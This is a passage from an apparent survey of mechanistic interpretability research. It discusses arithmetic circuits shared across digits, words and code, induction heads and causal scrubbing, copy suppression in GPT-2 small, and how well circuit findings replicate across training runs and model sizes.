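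Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, ran each circuit on the other circuits' tasks. Their models were much better at number words, perhaps because the numbers were smaller. Qwen3-8B solved 77% of the problems written in number words and 91% of those in digits. Each circuit consisted of the top 2.5% of the model's connections. The table gives faithfulness for some of the circuits in Qwen3-8B.

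| Circuit found on | Tested on sums in digits | Tested on sums in number words | Tested on word problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums in digits | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| Sums in number words | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.77 |
| Word problems | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.99 |
| Writing digits out as words | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.78 |
| Writing number words as digits | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.82 |
| Choosing "is" or "are" | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.23 |

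The circuits for digits and number words are almost interchangeable, although neither is very faithful on its own task. De Varda and colleagues found low overlap, but the two results probably differ less than they seem to. Their study counted individual neurons, which tend to overlap less than larger components, and most of their models could barely do the task in words. They suggest that a model shares circuits to the extent that it can do both formats. If so, one would expect more sharing here.

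The results on word problems are harder to interpret. A circuit for sums in digits has a faithfulness of 0.80 on them, but a circuit for turning "2 * 12 + 3" into "two times twelve plus three", a task that involves no calculation, scores 0.78. The circuits may therefore share with word problems the handling of numbers, such as recognising them and moving them to the end of the prompt, rather than the calculation. Part of the spelling circuits' success could also come from surplus connections. When the researchers reduced each circuit to the smallest one with a faithfulness above 0.85 on its own task, the spelling circuits did worse on other tasks.

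Qwen3-8B also solved only 37% of the word problems. Faithfulness here measures the model's preference for the right answer over the answer to the same story with different numbers. A circuit can preserve this preference even if the model answers with some third number.

### Repairing a failed sum

In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) looked for the bag of heuristics in three formats: symbols, short word problems and Python code. They used three Llama models and concentrated on the last token, from layer 16 onwards in Llama-3-8B. For each format they ranked the neurons by their effect on the answer, then kept those that ranked highly in all three. The most important neurons were also the most widely shared, since the lists overlapped most when they included only the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer.

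The late MLP layers depend heavily on these shared neurons. For addition and subtraction, the model performed almost normally when the researchers kept about 100 to 500 shared neurons per layer and set the other neurons in those layers to their average values. Removing the shared neurons quickly ruined performance, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect. The researchers left the attention heads and earlier layers intact throughout, so these experiments test calculation but not reading or routing.

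The researchers then tried to repair mistakes. They picked numbers that the model adds correctly in one format, such as Python, but incorrectly in another, such as symbols. They then patched the shared neurons' activity at the last token from the successful run into the failed one.

Naganna and colleagues describe results for mistakes in symbols, which they repaired with activity from code or word problems. With about 50 neurons per layer, this repaired more than 97% of failed additions and subtractions, and 80–85% of failed multiplications. Random neurons repaired almost none. Symbols are not always the easiest format, since Llama-3-8B got 97% of multiplications right in code, 75% in symbols and 65% in word problems.

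Naganna and colleagues conclude that the failures come mainly from the activity of a shared circuit, not from separate circuits for each format. But the patch may carry the finished answer. Suppose the model gets 83 for 36 + 47 in Python but 73 in symbols. Some neurons in the patch raise the scores of numbers in a certain range, and others raise the scores of numbers with a certain last digit. Copying their activity from the Python run into the symbolic run would favour 83 even if the symbolic run had received the wrong numbers or calculated nothing.

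Two details make this explanation plausible. First, a simple classifier can predict the answer from the model's activity with more than 50% accuracy from layer 19 onwards, and the patch extends well beyond that layer. Second, of the labels given to the shared addition neurons on symbolic prompts, 79% describe the result, such as its range or remainder, and the rest describe the numbers being added.

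A donor with different numbers would help distinguish the explanations. If researchers copied activity from "25 + 16" in Python into the failed "36 + 47" in symbols, an answer of 41 would mean that the patch carries the donor's result, while 83 would mean that it restored a working state in which the model could add its own numbers. Naganna and colleagues include mismatched donors among their experimental settings, but discuss results only for matched donors and random neurons. A low repair rate with mismatched donors would not be enough to distinguish the explanations, because the test depends on which wrong answer the model gives. Restricting the patch to layers before the answer is readable would also help.

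The repair still shows that late layers respond to these neurons in much the same way across formats. The neurons' apparent roles were also fairly stable. The rule types assigned to a neuron overlapped by 0.75 on average between pairs of formats, though only 31% of neurons received exactly the same types in all three formats. Some of this agreement is built into the method, because the labels for results depend partly on a neuron's output weights, which don't change with the prompt.

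### Getting the numbers to the last token

Nikankin and colleagues had found that attention heads bring the numbers to the last position. Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, asked how little of this movement Llama-3-8B needs. They restricted the model in three ways:

- Up to layer 14, no token could use information about the particular numbers elsewhere in the prompt. The researchers replaced its activity with the average over prompts that have the same token in that place but different numbers around it.
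- In layers 15 and 16, the last token could attend to all the others.
- From layer 17 on, each token could attend only to itself and the marker that opens the text.

With only two layers of communication, the model still solved 99.5% of the A + B + C problems that the full model solved. After the researchers removed 59 of the 64 heads in those two layers, accuracy was still 95.5%. Three of the five remaining heads each attended to one of the three numbers.

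Mamidanna and colleagues then tried the same restrictions on other wordings of two-number problems. The table gives the share of the full model's correct answers that the restricted model also got right.

| Wording of the addition problem | Addition | Subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| "A + B =" | 85.4% | 98.7% |
| "The sum of A and B is" | 100% | 100% |
| "What is the sum of A and B? Answer:" | 100% | 100% |
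| "If you add A to B, you will get" | 99.5% | 90.5% |
| A story about John's and Jane's cookies | 0.5% | 2.0% |
| A Python program that prints the result | 0.1% | 2.0% |

The full model solved more than 99% of the stories and programs. The restricted model kept more than 90% of the correct answers in all three wordings that put the sum in a plain English sentence, so natural wording alone doesn't explain its trouble with stories and programs. Mamidanna and colleagues suggest that the model needs additional components to understand the language or code in these tasks.

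Another possibility is that these prompts need an earlier routing step. The program assigns one number to `a` and another to `b`, then prints `a+b`. The model may link each letter to its value when it reaches `a+b`, and only then pass the values on to the last token. The prompt "The sum of A and B is" doesn't need this step. If the averages came from prompts with the same wording, as in the main experiments, the restricted model would still have the information that the program adds two numbers, but it would lose any number that moved between tokens before layer 15.

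Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, provide evidence that the final step of the route is the same for word problems as for bare sums. They patched activity at the last token of simple word problems in an instruction-tuned Llama-3 8B, without restricting the rest of the model. The operation appeared at the last token around layers 13 and 14, the numbers arrived in layers 15 and 16, as they do for bare sums, and the calculation began around layer 18. This doesn't establish whether the same heads carry the numbers, but the failure in the table shouldn't be read as evidence that word problems use an entirely different route.

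### Reading the problem

Cheng and colleagues found the layers for the operation by comparing stories with the same numbers but different verbs. For example, the model should add if someone has five apples and buys three, but subtract if they eat three. The researchers call the sequence "abstract-then-compute".

They also moved the operation between problems. They took activity from a story that used letters and called for x − y, and inserted it into a story that called for 5 + 3. The model's output then shifted towards 2, the answer to 5 − 3. The inserted activity contained no numbers that could produce 2, so this is much better evidence of transfer than a patch that could contain the answer. The model seems to represent "subtract" in a form that doesn't depend on the story or on particular numbers, and its later layers can apply it to whichever numbers the problem contains. Both prompts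 were stories, though, so the experiment doesn't show that the minus sign in "5 - 3 =" produces the same activity.

Models sometimes fail at the calculation rather than at reading the problem. Using GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that take two to eight steps, Cheng and colleagues tested separately whether models could write the right expression and calculate it. Without written working, the models were better at writing the expression than at calculating it. When they could write out their steps, average accuracy rose by 59 percentage points on calculation but by only 7 to 18 points on finding the expression. In the study by de Varda and colleagues, by contrast, most models could do the calculations when the numbers were in digits but failed when they were in words. A likely reason for the difference is that GSM8K requires several calculations at once, while de Varda and colleagues'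 problems needed only one or two but spelled out the numbers in an unusual way.

For the Llama models, the evidence for transfer is strongest at the calculating stage, where the models use some of the same important neurons for symbols, stories and code. Routing transfers in part, because the models use the same layers for the last step in stories but seem to need other steps first. Results on bare symbols help least in explaining how a model interprets the problem, since a plus sign leaves very little to interpret. Almost all of this evidence comes from models that represent each number up to 999 as a single token, and models that split numbers into digits may divide the work differently.

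### Weighing evidence in symbols and sentences

In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) tried a similar transfer with a task that involves comparing amounts. They gave Pythia-410M, a small open model, a row of 200 symbols, each B or C, followed by 50 copies of A and a request for one of two words, such as "yes" or "no". Neither word was correct. They measured how much the model's preference between the words changed when the number of Bs rose from 50 to 150, and selected eight heads that contributed most to the change.

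They then tested these heads on a task in English. The prompt contains 16 reports, such as "the item is open" or "the item is not closed", which both support "open". The model has to judge whether more reports support one state than the other. The researchers balanced the wording so that counting the words "open" and "closed" doesn't give the answer. The model was right 77% of the time. Removing the eight heads lowered its accuracy by 8.2 percentage points. Removing random heads from the same layers lowered it by 0.8 points, and removing eight heads selected on the English task itself lowered it by 15.2 points.

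Heads found with rows of letters had about half the effect of heads found with real sentences. This is substantial transfer for such different prompts, but both tasks end in "yes" or "no". Li and colleagues acknowledge that the heads may help the model weigh the evidence or may only help it express the answer.

Some of their other results suggest that the answer words matter. In the symbolic task, they selected heads using the answers "various" and "successful", then changed the answers. Removing these heads eliminated 77% of the count's effect when the answers were "yes" and "no", but only 38% when they were "cat" and "dog". Newly selected heads eliminated 81% and 64%, respectively. Removing the selected heads' output at the symbols instead of at the end of the prompt had almost no effect. One could select eight heads on an unrelated yes-or-no task and remove those instead to find out how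 much of the 8.2-point drop has to do with evidence.

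## Checking mechanisms against natural text

The word problems, programs and reports in the last section look more like ordinary writing than rows of symbols do, but researchers wrote all of them for their experiments. Natural text, such as a web page or a novel, rarely offers the pair of answers that a logit difference needs. Researchers instead treat the token that actually comes next as the answer and measure the model's loss:

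$$\text{loss} = -\log p(\text{actual next token})$$

If the model gives the actual next token a probability of 0.5, its loss on that token is 0.69. A lower loss means a better prediction.

A check on natural text can show that a mechanism is present, if its components become active in the expected way, and that it matters, if predictions get worse without it. It can also test whether the description of the mechanism is complete, by measuring how well the model predicts when the components are limited to the described behavior. Researchers have tried all three checks on induction heads, which copy the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token.

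### How induction heads work

Suppose a page mentions Mr Dursley, a name that a model may split into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley". The model has now read "Mrs Durs" and has to predict the next token. Two heads in different layers work together to produce "ley":

1. A previous-token head in an earlier layer copies information about each token to the token after it. The position of the first "ley" now also holds the information that "urs" came before it.
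2. At the second "urs", the induction head looks for a position that has "urs" as its preceding token. This leads it to attend to the first "ley".
3. The induction head copies "ley" to the output, which raises that token's score.

The second head needs the output of the first, so a standard one-layer model can't do this. The rule works for any tokens, including ones that never appeared together in training.

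*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines induction heads by a test in which a model reads a sequence of random tokens followed by a repeat of the same sequence. A head passes if it attends to the token that followed the current token earlier in the sequence (prefix matching) and raises the output score of that token (copying). The test covers only artificial sequences, so a head that passes may do something else on natural text, such as a web page.

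### The evidence from 2022

Olsson's team proposed that induction heads might be the main mechanism of in-context learning, which they defined as the improvement in a model's predictions as it reads more of a text. They measured this improvement as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a passage. The measure uses ordinary training text, so it doesn't depend on choosing a task.

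They followed 34 models through training. In models with more than one layer, the difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 in a short period, roughly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. A difference of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the actual next token about 1.5 times as much probability late in a passage as early on. Induction heads formed during the same period. One-layer models developed neither the heads nor the improvement.

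In the first paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, the models were better at completing "The Dursleys", which occurs several times, after this period. They were worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs". The induction rule predicts both changes, which makes the example more convincing than successes alone would be.

Still, something else could have caused both changes. The models might have learned at this point to combine heads from different layers, which would allow many other mechanisms besides induction heads. Olsson and colleagues therefore changed some models so that each position's key could include the preceding token without help from an earlier head. In-context learning then appeared in one-layer models too, and earlier in deeper ones. This shows that matching on the preceding token is enough to produce a large improvement,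 but part of the improvement in larger models might come from other mechanisms.

The most direct evidence came from removing attention heads. In small models without MLP layers, almost all in-context learning seemed to come from induction heads. In small models with MLP layers, removing induction heads also greatly reduced in-context learning, but the researchers considered this only suggestive evidence that the heads were the main mechanism. MLP layers may work with the heads, which makes the effect of removing a head harder to interpret.

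The researchers did no ablations on the full-scale models, which had up to 13 billion parameters. They based their argument that induction heads matter most in these models on the timing, with only about 15 points during training to compare, and on the similarity to smaller models. In one large model, they also found heads that passed the random-token test and did more abstract things. One attended to the matching word in a sentence's translation. Another helped label pairs such as "purple snake" by type (colour and animal), and placed about 65% of its attention on earlier examples of the right type. These cases show that a head can do more than literal copying, but the researchers called them anecdotal.

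### Removing heads from larger models

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, ablated attention heads in two larger models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. They used few-shot prompts, in which the model sees several solved examples before a new question. They ranked heads by prefix matching on random tokens and replaced the outputs of the top 1% with those heads' average outputs over unrelated English text. As a control, they did the same to random heads from the same layers.

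Some of their tasks were artificial. The model might have to label a letter sequence such as "X H X H" as "Foo" and one without a pattern as "Bar", or give one label to a fruit followed by an animal and the other to a piece of furniture followed by a profession. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. The table shows Llama-3-8B's accuracy with ten examples in the prompt.

| Task | Full model | Top 1% of induction heads removed | Only their induction pattern blocked | Random 1% of heads removed |
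|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two letters repeat (X H X H) | 91.3% | 59.7% | 65.3% | 85.9% |
| One letter, then another three times (V D D D) | 91.5% | 67.9% | 68.7% | 86.5% |
| Letters mirrored around a centre (X B V B X) | 80.4% | 53.0% | 56.5% | 74.6% |
| Types of word pair | 99.4% | 96.2% | 97.3% | 99.3% |

The word-pair task required a larger ablation. Removing a selected 3% of the heads reduced accuracy to 69.4%, while removing a random 3% left it at 98.3%. No other pair in the prompt had the same first word as the question, so the model couldn't answer by copying the label of a literal match. This is good evidence that the model matches pairs more loosely, by category.

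In the blocked-pattern experiments, the researchers kept the heads but stopped each token from attending to whatever had followed similar tokens before. In Llama-3-8B, this did almost as much damage as removing the heads, and in InternLM2-20B it did more. The heads' contribution on these tasks therefore seems to depend on the attention pattern that defines them.

Crosbie and Shutova also had the model classify real sentences, for example judging whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative. They measured how much better the model did with ten examples than with none. In Llama-3-8B, removing the top 1% of induction heads reduced this improvement by 63.8% on a task about whether sentences are subjective, compared with 11.8% for removing random heads. On the film reviews, it reduced the improvement by 113%, so the model did worse with examples than without them. The induction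 heads had no clear special role in detecting hate speech, however.

The prompts arrange natural sentences in an unnatural format, since people rarely write ten labelled reviews in a row. The researchers also tested the blocked attention pattern only on the artificial tasks. For real sentences, they showed that the heads matter, but not that induction is the reason.

### A second kind of head in few-shot prompts

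Some heads with high prefix-matching scores may also be function-vector heads, which carry a representation of the task a prompt demonstrates. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), Yin and Steinhardt found that few-shot performance depends mainly on function-vector heads, and that many of these heads behave like induction heads earlier in training.

In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison in an ordinary model with 3 billion parameters and two variants that reuse layers. To separate the two types of head, they left the top 2% of function-vector heads out of the ranking of induction heads, and vice versa. In all three models, removing function-vector heads did more damage on 19 few-shot tasks than removing induction heads. On educational web pages, removing induction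 heads did more to reduce the improvement from early to late tokens.

Function-vector heads also matter on web pages. When the researchers removed 9% of the heads in the ordinary model, function-vector heads still mattered more than induction heads for predicting late tokens. The two results are compatible because removing function-vector heads does similar damage across most of a text. Olsson and colleagues measured the difference between the losses at the 50th and 500th tokens, so equal damage to both cancels out. Their measure therefore highlights components that become more important as the text goes on, and it can miss others that matter throughout.

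The results also affect how to interpret the earlier few-shot ablations. Crosbie and Shutova selected heads by prefix matching alone, so they may also have removed some function-vector heads. Their random control shows that removing just any 1% of heads from those layers doesn't have the same effect, but the heads they selected could still have a second function. To rule that out, they would have had to measure both functions in the same heads, as Kapl and colleagues did.

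### Testing the selected heads on web pages

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) checked whether attention heads found on artificial sequences also matter on ordinary web pages, which don't encourage a model to look for patterns the way a few-shot prompt does. Each artificial sequence contained two random tokens, A and B, followed by other tokens and then A again. Xu selected heads that gave B at least 50 times the attention it would get if a head spread its attention evenly.

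Four heads met this threshold in OLMoE, a model that uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token. Removing these heads reduced accuracy on the artificial sequences from 4.8% to zero. An accuracy of 4.8% is low, but far better than random guessing among thousands of tokens.

Xu then used OpenWebText, an open recreation of GPT-2's training data, and chose positions where the actual next token had already appeared on the page. Removing the four heads affected accuracy 7.5 times as much as removing random heads from the same layers, and affected the correct token's logit 13.5 times as much. In Pythia-410M, heads selected on artificial sequences also mattered on natural text.

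The ratio of 7.5 divides by the effect of removing a single random set of heads, and it could change considerably with another set because these effects varied a lot. In another of Xu's experiments on OLMoE, accuracy on the artificial sequences after removing random heads ranged from 3.9% to 15.6% across eight samples, so some removals raised accuracy. In Pythia 1B, one random removal raised accuracy from 4% to 36%.

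The test also includes positions where the model doesn't need induction. A common word like "the" will already have appeared on most pages, and a model can often predict it from grammar without using the earlier occurrence. A stricter test would use only positions where the current token had appeared before, followed by the same next token. The ablation supports the claim that these heads contribute more on real text than their neighbours do, which is weaker than Xu's conclusion that the circuit found on artificial sequences is the one that does induction on real text.

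### How complete the textbook account is

A method called causal scrubbing tests the three-step explanation of how an induction head finds the right token, which none of these ablations does. It keeps the component that an ordinary ablation would remove. The researcher specifies what information each part of the mechanism uses, then replaces all the other information that part receives with values from an unrelated text. If the explanation is right, the model's predictions should hardly change.

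Researchers applied this method to a model with two attention layers, eight heads per layer and no MLPs. They found two induction heads in the second layer and one previous-token head in the first. They tested the model on OpenWebText, at tokens after which looking back at earlier text is often more useful for predicting the next token than knowing which words usually follow each other. They did not check whether induction would work in each passage, so the test included cases where it gives the wrong answer.

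The intact model had a loss of 0.160 at these positions. When the researchers gave the induction heads an unrelated text to read, the loss rose to 0.213. The difference of 0.053 is what the heads contribute. If $L$ is the loss after scrubbing, the share of this contribution that an account recovers is

$$\text{recovered} = \frac{0.213 - L}{0.213 - 0.160}$$

Under the textbook account, the head's value, which determines what it copies, should depend only on the token at the attended position. The query, which determines what the head looks for, should depend only on the current token. The key, which the head compares with the query at each earlier position, should come only from the previous-token head. The researchers scrubbed the three inputs separately and then together.

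| Account | Value only | Query only | Key only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 90% | 51% | 79% | 35% |
| Also includes average effects of the other first-layer heads | 97% | 76% | 86% | 62% |
| Also matches on the last three tokens | 97% | 87% | 91% | 76% |
| Also lets four first-layer heads work normally | 97% | 98% | 97% | 91% |
| Restricts those heads again, but adds what three of them do with repeated tokens | 97% | 97% | 91% | 86% |

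The textbook account recovers only 35%, which corresponds to a loss of about 0.194. In each row, the combined figure is within about one percentage point of the product of the other three, so three descriptions that each look passable can combine into a poor one. For the textbook account, the product is 0.90 × 0.51 × 0.79 = 0.36.

The refinements add details missing from the textbook account. First-layer heads often attend to the current token and change its representation, and the induction heads seem to rely on the changed version. The induction heads also use more than one token to find a match. In "Mrs Durs", both "D" and "urs" match the earlier name, which is better evidence that "ley" comes next than "urs" alone.

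Three of the first-layer heads were harder to describe because they attend to every earlier copy of the current token. Their attention therefore varies from text to text, and replacing it with an average loses information. But every copy of a token has the same representation in the first layer, so attending to an earlier copy has the same result as attending to the current token. The account in the last row therefore treats these heads as if they always attended to the current token.

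That account recovers slightly less than the one above it, but it is more informative, because the account with 91% lets four heads work normally without explaining what they do. An account that let every component work normally would recover 100% and explain nothing. A recovery score therefore means little unless we also know how much the account rules out.

Despite the 35% result, induction heads clearly contribute on web text, and the three textbook steps describe part of how they do it. When the researchers asked some of the people behind the 2022 study to guess the result, their guesses were roughly right. Specialists already thought of the three steps as a simplification, although a reader who had seen only the random-token test might not realize this.

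### When a word has several continuations

Random sequences also rarely contain a problem that is common in natural text. In a sequence that simply repeats, only one token has usually followed the current token before. But on a page about California and Texas, "San" may have come before both "Francisco" and "Antonio", and the textbook rule doesn't determine which one to copy.

In *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025) built sequences with this ambiguity by arranging the same few tokens in several orders, such as "b c a" and "c b a", and repeating these blocks in a random order. The token after "c" could be "a" or "b", depending on the block. All three Qwen2.5 models they tested, with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, learned to predict the sequences.

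Induction heads in early layers attended to both earlier successors. As the sequence went on, some induction heads in later layers came to attend to successors from the matching type of block. When the researchers removed all the induction heads, accuracy fell to chance in the two smaller models and fell sharply in the largest. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect.

They also found where some of the extra information comes from. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, they removed a head that attends one token back, as the previous-token head does in the textbook account. An induction head in the next layer still mostly attended to successors of the current token, but it almost completely lost its ability to pick the ones from the right context. The previous-token head must therefore pass on more than the identity of the previous token. By that layer, the previous position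 may already contain information about the tokens before it.

This fits the causal scrubbing result, in which matching on several tokens worked better than matching on one. But the evidence from language is much more limited. Saanum and colleagues wrote 32 prompts like the one about San Antonio and San Francisco, and compared a later induction head with an early one. The later head attended more to the city that fitted the context, while the early one attended about equally to both. This shows that the later head is more selective in sentences too, but these sentences were written for the test, and the comparison doesn't measure how much the model's answer depends on that head.

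### Heads that seemed to oppose the right answer

Researchers found induction heads on artificial sequences and then examined them on ordinary text, with mixed results. Another case began with the IOI study, in which Wang and colleagues found two heads that make GPT-2 small less likely to give the right name. It is odd that training would produce such heads.

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Copy Suppression*, looked at what one of these heads, called L10H7, does across OpenWebText. They found that it mainly suppresses copying. A passage that begins "All's fair in love and" shows the three steps:

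1. Earlier layers predict "love", because it has already occurred and words often recur.
2. L10H7 attends from the end of the text back to the earlier "love".
3. It lowers the score of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

The same steps explain L10H7's behaviour in IOI. The Name Mover Heads copy "Mary" to the end of the sentence, so L10H7 finds a predicted word that has already occurred and lowers its score. "Mary" is the correct answer here, so the head makes the model less confident in the right answer, but not by enough to change it.

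The right answer in every original IOI sentence is a copied name, so the templates couldn't show whether head L10H7 lowers the probability of the right answer or of any word the model is about to copy. A web page about millions of Adobe users who picked easy-to-guess passwords separates the two. Without L10H7, the model would have predicted "Adobe" again where the next word was "passwords", and the head improved the prediction by making "Adobe" less likely. The IOI experiments measured the head's effect correctly, but describing it as lowering the right answer would have led to the wrong prediction for this passage.

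McDougall and colleagues first tested the new description on examples from the 5% of predictions that L10H7 helped most, which account for half of the loss it prevents. In 80% of these examples, a word from the text was among the model's top ten predictions before the head acted, received the head's highest or second-highest attention, and was among the ten words whose scores the head lowered most.

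They also examined the head's weights, which don't depend on any choice of text. For 84.7% of the tokens in GPT-2 small's vocabulary, attending to a token would put it among the ten tokens whose scores the head lowers most. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of" and "the". In real passages where the head attended strongly to a token, that token was among the ten most suppressed in 78.2% of cases. The weights were therefore a fairly accurate guide to the head's behavior on real text.

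### How much of one head copy suppression explains

To measure completeness, the researchers removed everything L10H7 does except copy suppression. At each position, they let the head respond normally only to the 5% of earlier tokens that the model considered most likely to come next. From the head's response to each of these, they kept only the part that lowers that token's own score. They then compared the model's predictions with the original ones, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence introduced earlier:

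$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{copy suppression only}}}{D_{\text{head removed}}}$$

Both divergences are averages over OpenWebText, and "removed" refers to the head's direct effect on the output, which accounts for most of its effect on the loss. Copy suppression explained 76.9% of the head's effect, meaning that the reduced head caused about 23% as much divergence as removing the head. On the 1% of predictions that the head affects most, copy suppression explained 88.1%.

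Copy suppression explained 82% of L10H7's effect when the researchers measured the average change in loss, but only 45% when they measured the size of the change on each token, regardless of direction. Errors in opposite directions cancel out in the first measure but not in the second. L10H7 makes almost as many predictions worse as it makes better, so there is a lot to cancel. An account can therefore explain why a head helps on average while explaining its effect on individual tokens much less well.

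The score would also be easier to interpret if heads that do something else scored low. The restrictions on attention and output preserved more than half of the effect of many other heads, so some of L10H7's 76.9% may reflect how lenient the test is. L10H7 still scored higher than any other head in the last three layers of GPT-2 small.

The description is also slightly too narrow. After "prisons", L10H7 may suppress "prison" most, and it treats other related forms of a word similarly. The researchers also say they can't explain exactly when the head suppresses a word or how strongly. Even so, this account covers far more text than the original IOI explanation, because the researchers tested it on a broad sample of text like GPT-2's training data.

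The broader account also helps explain why GPT-2 small compensated so well when Wang and colleagues removed the Name Movers. Besides activating the backup heads, the removal weakens the model's prediction of "Mary", which leaves less for L10H7 and the other negative head to suppress. This part of the compensation is a side effect of general copy suppression, not a backup mechanism for IOI. McDougall and colleagues estimate that the two negative heads account for 39% of the compensation.

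They also connected the heads to the random-token test. Olsson and colleagues had noticed heads that do the opposite of induction, lowering the score of the token that followed the current one the last time it appeared. Across several families of models, heads that strongly suppressed the right name in IOI also tended to behave this way on random tokens. Both tests make a model predict a word it has already seen, which triggers copy suppression. A researcher who had used only one of the tests could easily have named the heads too specifically.

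### Sums that the text only implies

For induction and copy suppression, researchers decided in advance which behaviour to look for in natural text. Researchers can also start with a component and look for passages that activate it, as Lindsey and colleagues did with the addition features of Claude 3.5 Haiku. One of these features is active when the model adds a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, as in 36 + 59, and helps it produce an answer ending in 5.

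The features were also active in text that contains no written sum, including academic citations in which the model had to predict a year. For example, if a journal published its first volume in 1960 and one volume each year after that, volume 36 appeared in 1995, because 1959 + 36 = 1995. This sum has the same last digits as 36 + 59. The number 1959 doesn't appear in the citation, so the model must have learned roughly when the journal began.

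This goes further than the word problems and programs in the last section, which state both numbers and make it fairly clear that they need to be added. A researcher designing new formats for an addition task would probably not have thought of citations. Searching for passages that activate a feature can reveal such uses, but it tends to return the clearest examples, so it gives little idea of how often the feature is active for other reasons.

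A feature's activity in a citation shows only that the mechanism is present there. To find out whether the model's prediction depends on the feature, a researcher has to change it. One test replaces it with the feature for adding two numbers that end in 9. If the model uses the feature to calculate the year, it should now predict a year ending in 8.

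## Repeating a finding in other models

The study of journal citations covered only Claude 3.5 Haiku, and another model might compute the year differently. Most circuit research has this limitation. *Position* (2026) points out that researchers who find a circuit in GPT-2 small usually don't know whether GPT-2 Medium has it too, or whether retraining GPT-2 small would produce it again. IOI is an exception, since Merullo and colleagues found similar heads in GPT-2 Medium, but even that model is tiny compared with the ones people use.

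A researcher could justify extending a finding to a larger model by arguing that the mechanism is so useful for predicting text that training will produce it in almost any model. Otherwise, the researcher has to check a sample of models and generalise from it. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Sean Trott notes that the available models aren't a representative sample of possible ones, because companies and labs release models for their own reasons.

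### Five kinds of correspondence

To check whether two models share a mechanism, researchers must first decide what counts as the same mechanism. Trott proposes five ways mechanisms may correspond. The table applies them to previous-token heads, which attend to the token just before the current one.

| Correspondence | What a researcher might claim |
|---|---|
| Function | Every model has heads that attend to the preceding token |
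| Time of emergence | The heads appear after about 2 billion tokens of training |
| Position | The heads are in layer 3, or about halfway through the layers |
| Relation to other parts | The heads supply information to induction heads in later layers |
| Place in weight space | The heads' weights lie in the same region of the space of possible weights |

Trott considers a shared function the minimum requirement for saying that two models have the same mechanism. Other similarities can make a match more convincing, but a head in the right layer that does something else isn't the same mechanism.

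Trott tested timing and position using Pythia, a family of open models released with snapshots from throughout their training. The test covered four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine random seeds of each. The seeds of a given size share a design and training data but start from different random weights. At 16 points in training, each model read ten English stories, and Trott calculated how much attention each head gave to the preceding token:

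$$R = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n} A_{i,i-1}$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens in a sentence, and $A$ again stands for shares of attention.

At all four model sizes, the highest score in each model rose sharply after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. A single curve fitted to all 36 models explained 95% of the variation. Larger models developed the heads slightly earlier and reached higher scores. The training curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds at the same model size and 0.95 between sizes, although any two curves that rise once and then level off will correlate fairly well.

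The heads' layer was less consistent. In the smallest model, the strongest previous-token heads were in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others, and across model sizes they tended only somewhat towards the middle layers. Trott measured where the heads attend, not whether the models' predictions depend on them. The finding is also an easy one to repeat, as Trott acknowledges, because the heads are very simple and the models are closely related.

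*Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) is a much broader comparison, covering 67 open models from 38 families. It also found that the tokens in a document that get the most attention overall were largely the same across models, but the pattern of attention across heads was specific to each model.

### Training the same model again

For a whole task, the differences between seeds can be larger. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) examines ten training runs of Pythia-160M, all of which reached 91–99% accuracy on IOI. For each run, it looks for the smallest set of heads that could carry the answer with a success rate of at least 90%. One head was enough in two runs, two heads in four runs and three heads in another three. In the remaining run, the smallest set found had five heads.

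In one run, the best head was enough by itself on 99.4% of prompts, but in another run the best head was enough on only 23.6%. Someone who had studied only the first run could have published a one-head explanation that would have failed on the second run's model, which had the same design and nearly the same accuracy.

Xu also found that the heads needed for a task can be in different layers in different training runs. Xu trained a 51-million-parameter model six times on children's stories, with the added task of recalling a code mentioned earlier in the text. In one run, removing four heads in the first layer reduced accuracy from 84% to 15%, while removing all 32 heads in the last two layers left it at 83%. In another run, removing four heads in the last two layers reduced accuracy from 53% to 27%.

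A new training run may also fail to learn the task. According to *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026), most seeds of models the size of GPT-2 small often can't do IOI. All ten runs of Pythia-160M could do it, so the training data or the length of training probably matters too.

### Longer training and larger models

The algorithm might stay the same even if the heads vary this much. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) tested this in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, using Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They looked for the circuits behind IOI, greater-than and two grammar tasks at many points over 300 billion tokens of training.

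Individual attention heads changed function during training, while the models' performance stayed fairly stable. In Pythia-160M, one head started to copy names after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion, and other heads took over.

To see whether the IOI algorithm changed as well, Tigges and colleagues divided it into three links. Heads that detect the repetition inform the S-Inhibition Heads, which direct the Name Movers, which affect the output together with copy suppression heads. For each link, the researchers calculated

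$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{effect of ablating the expected heads}}{\text{effect of ablating everything that could affect the same step}}$$

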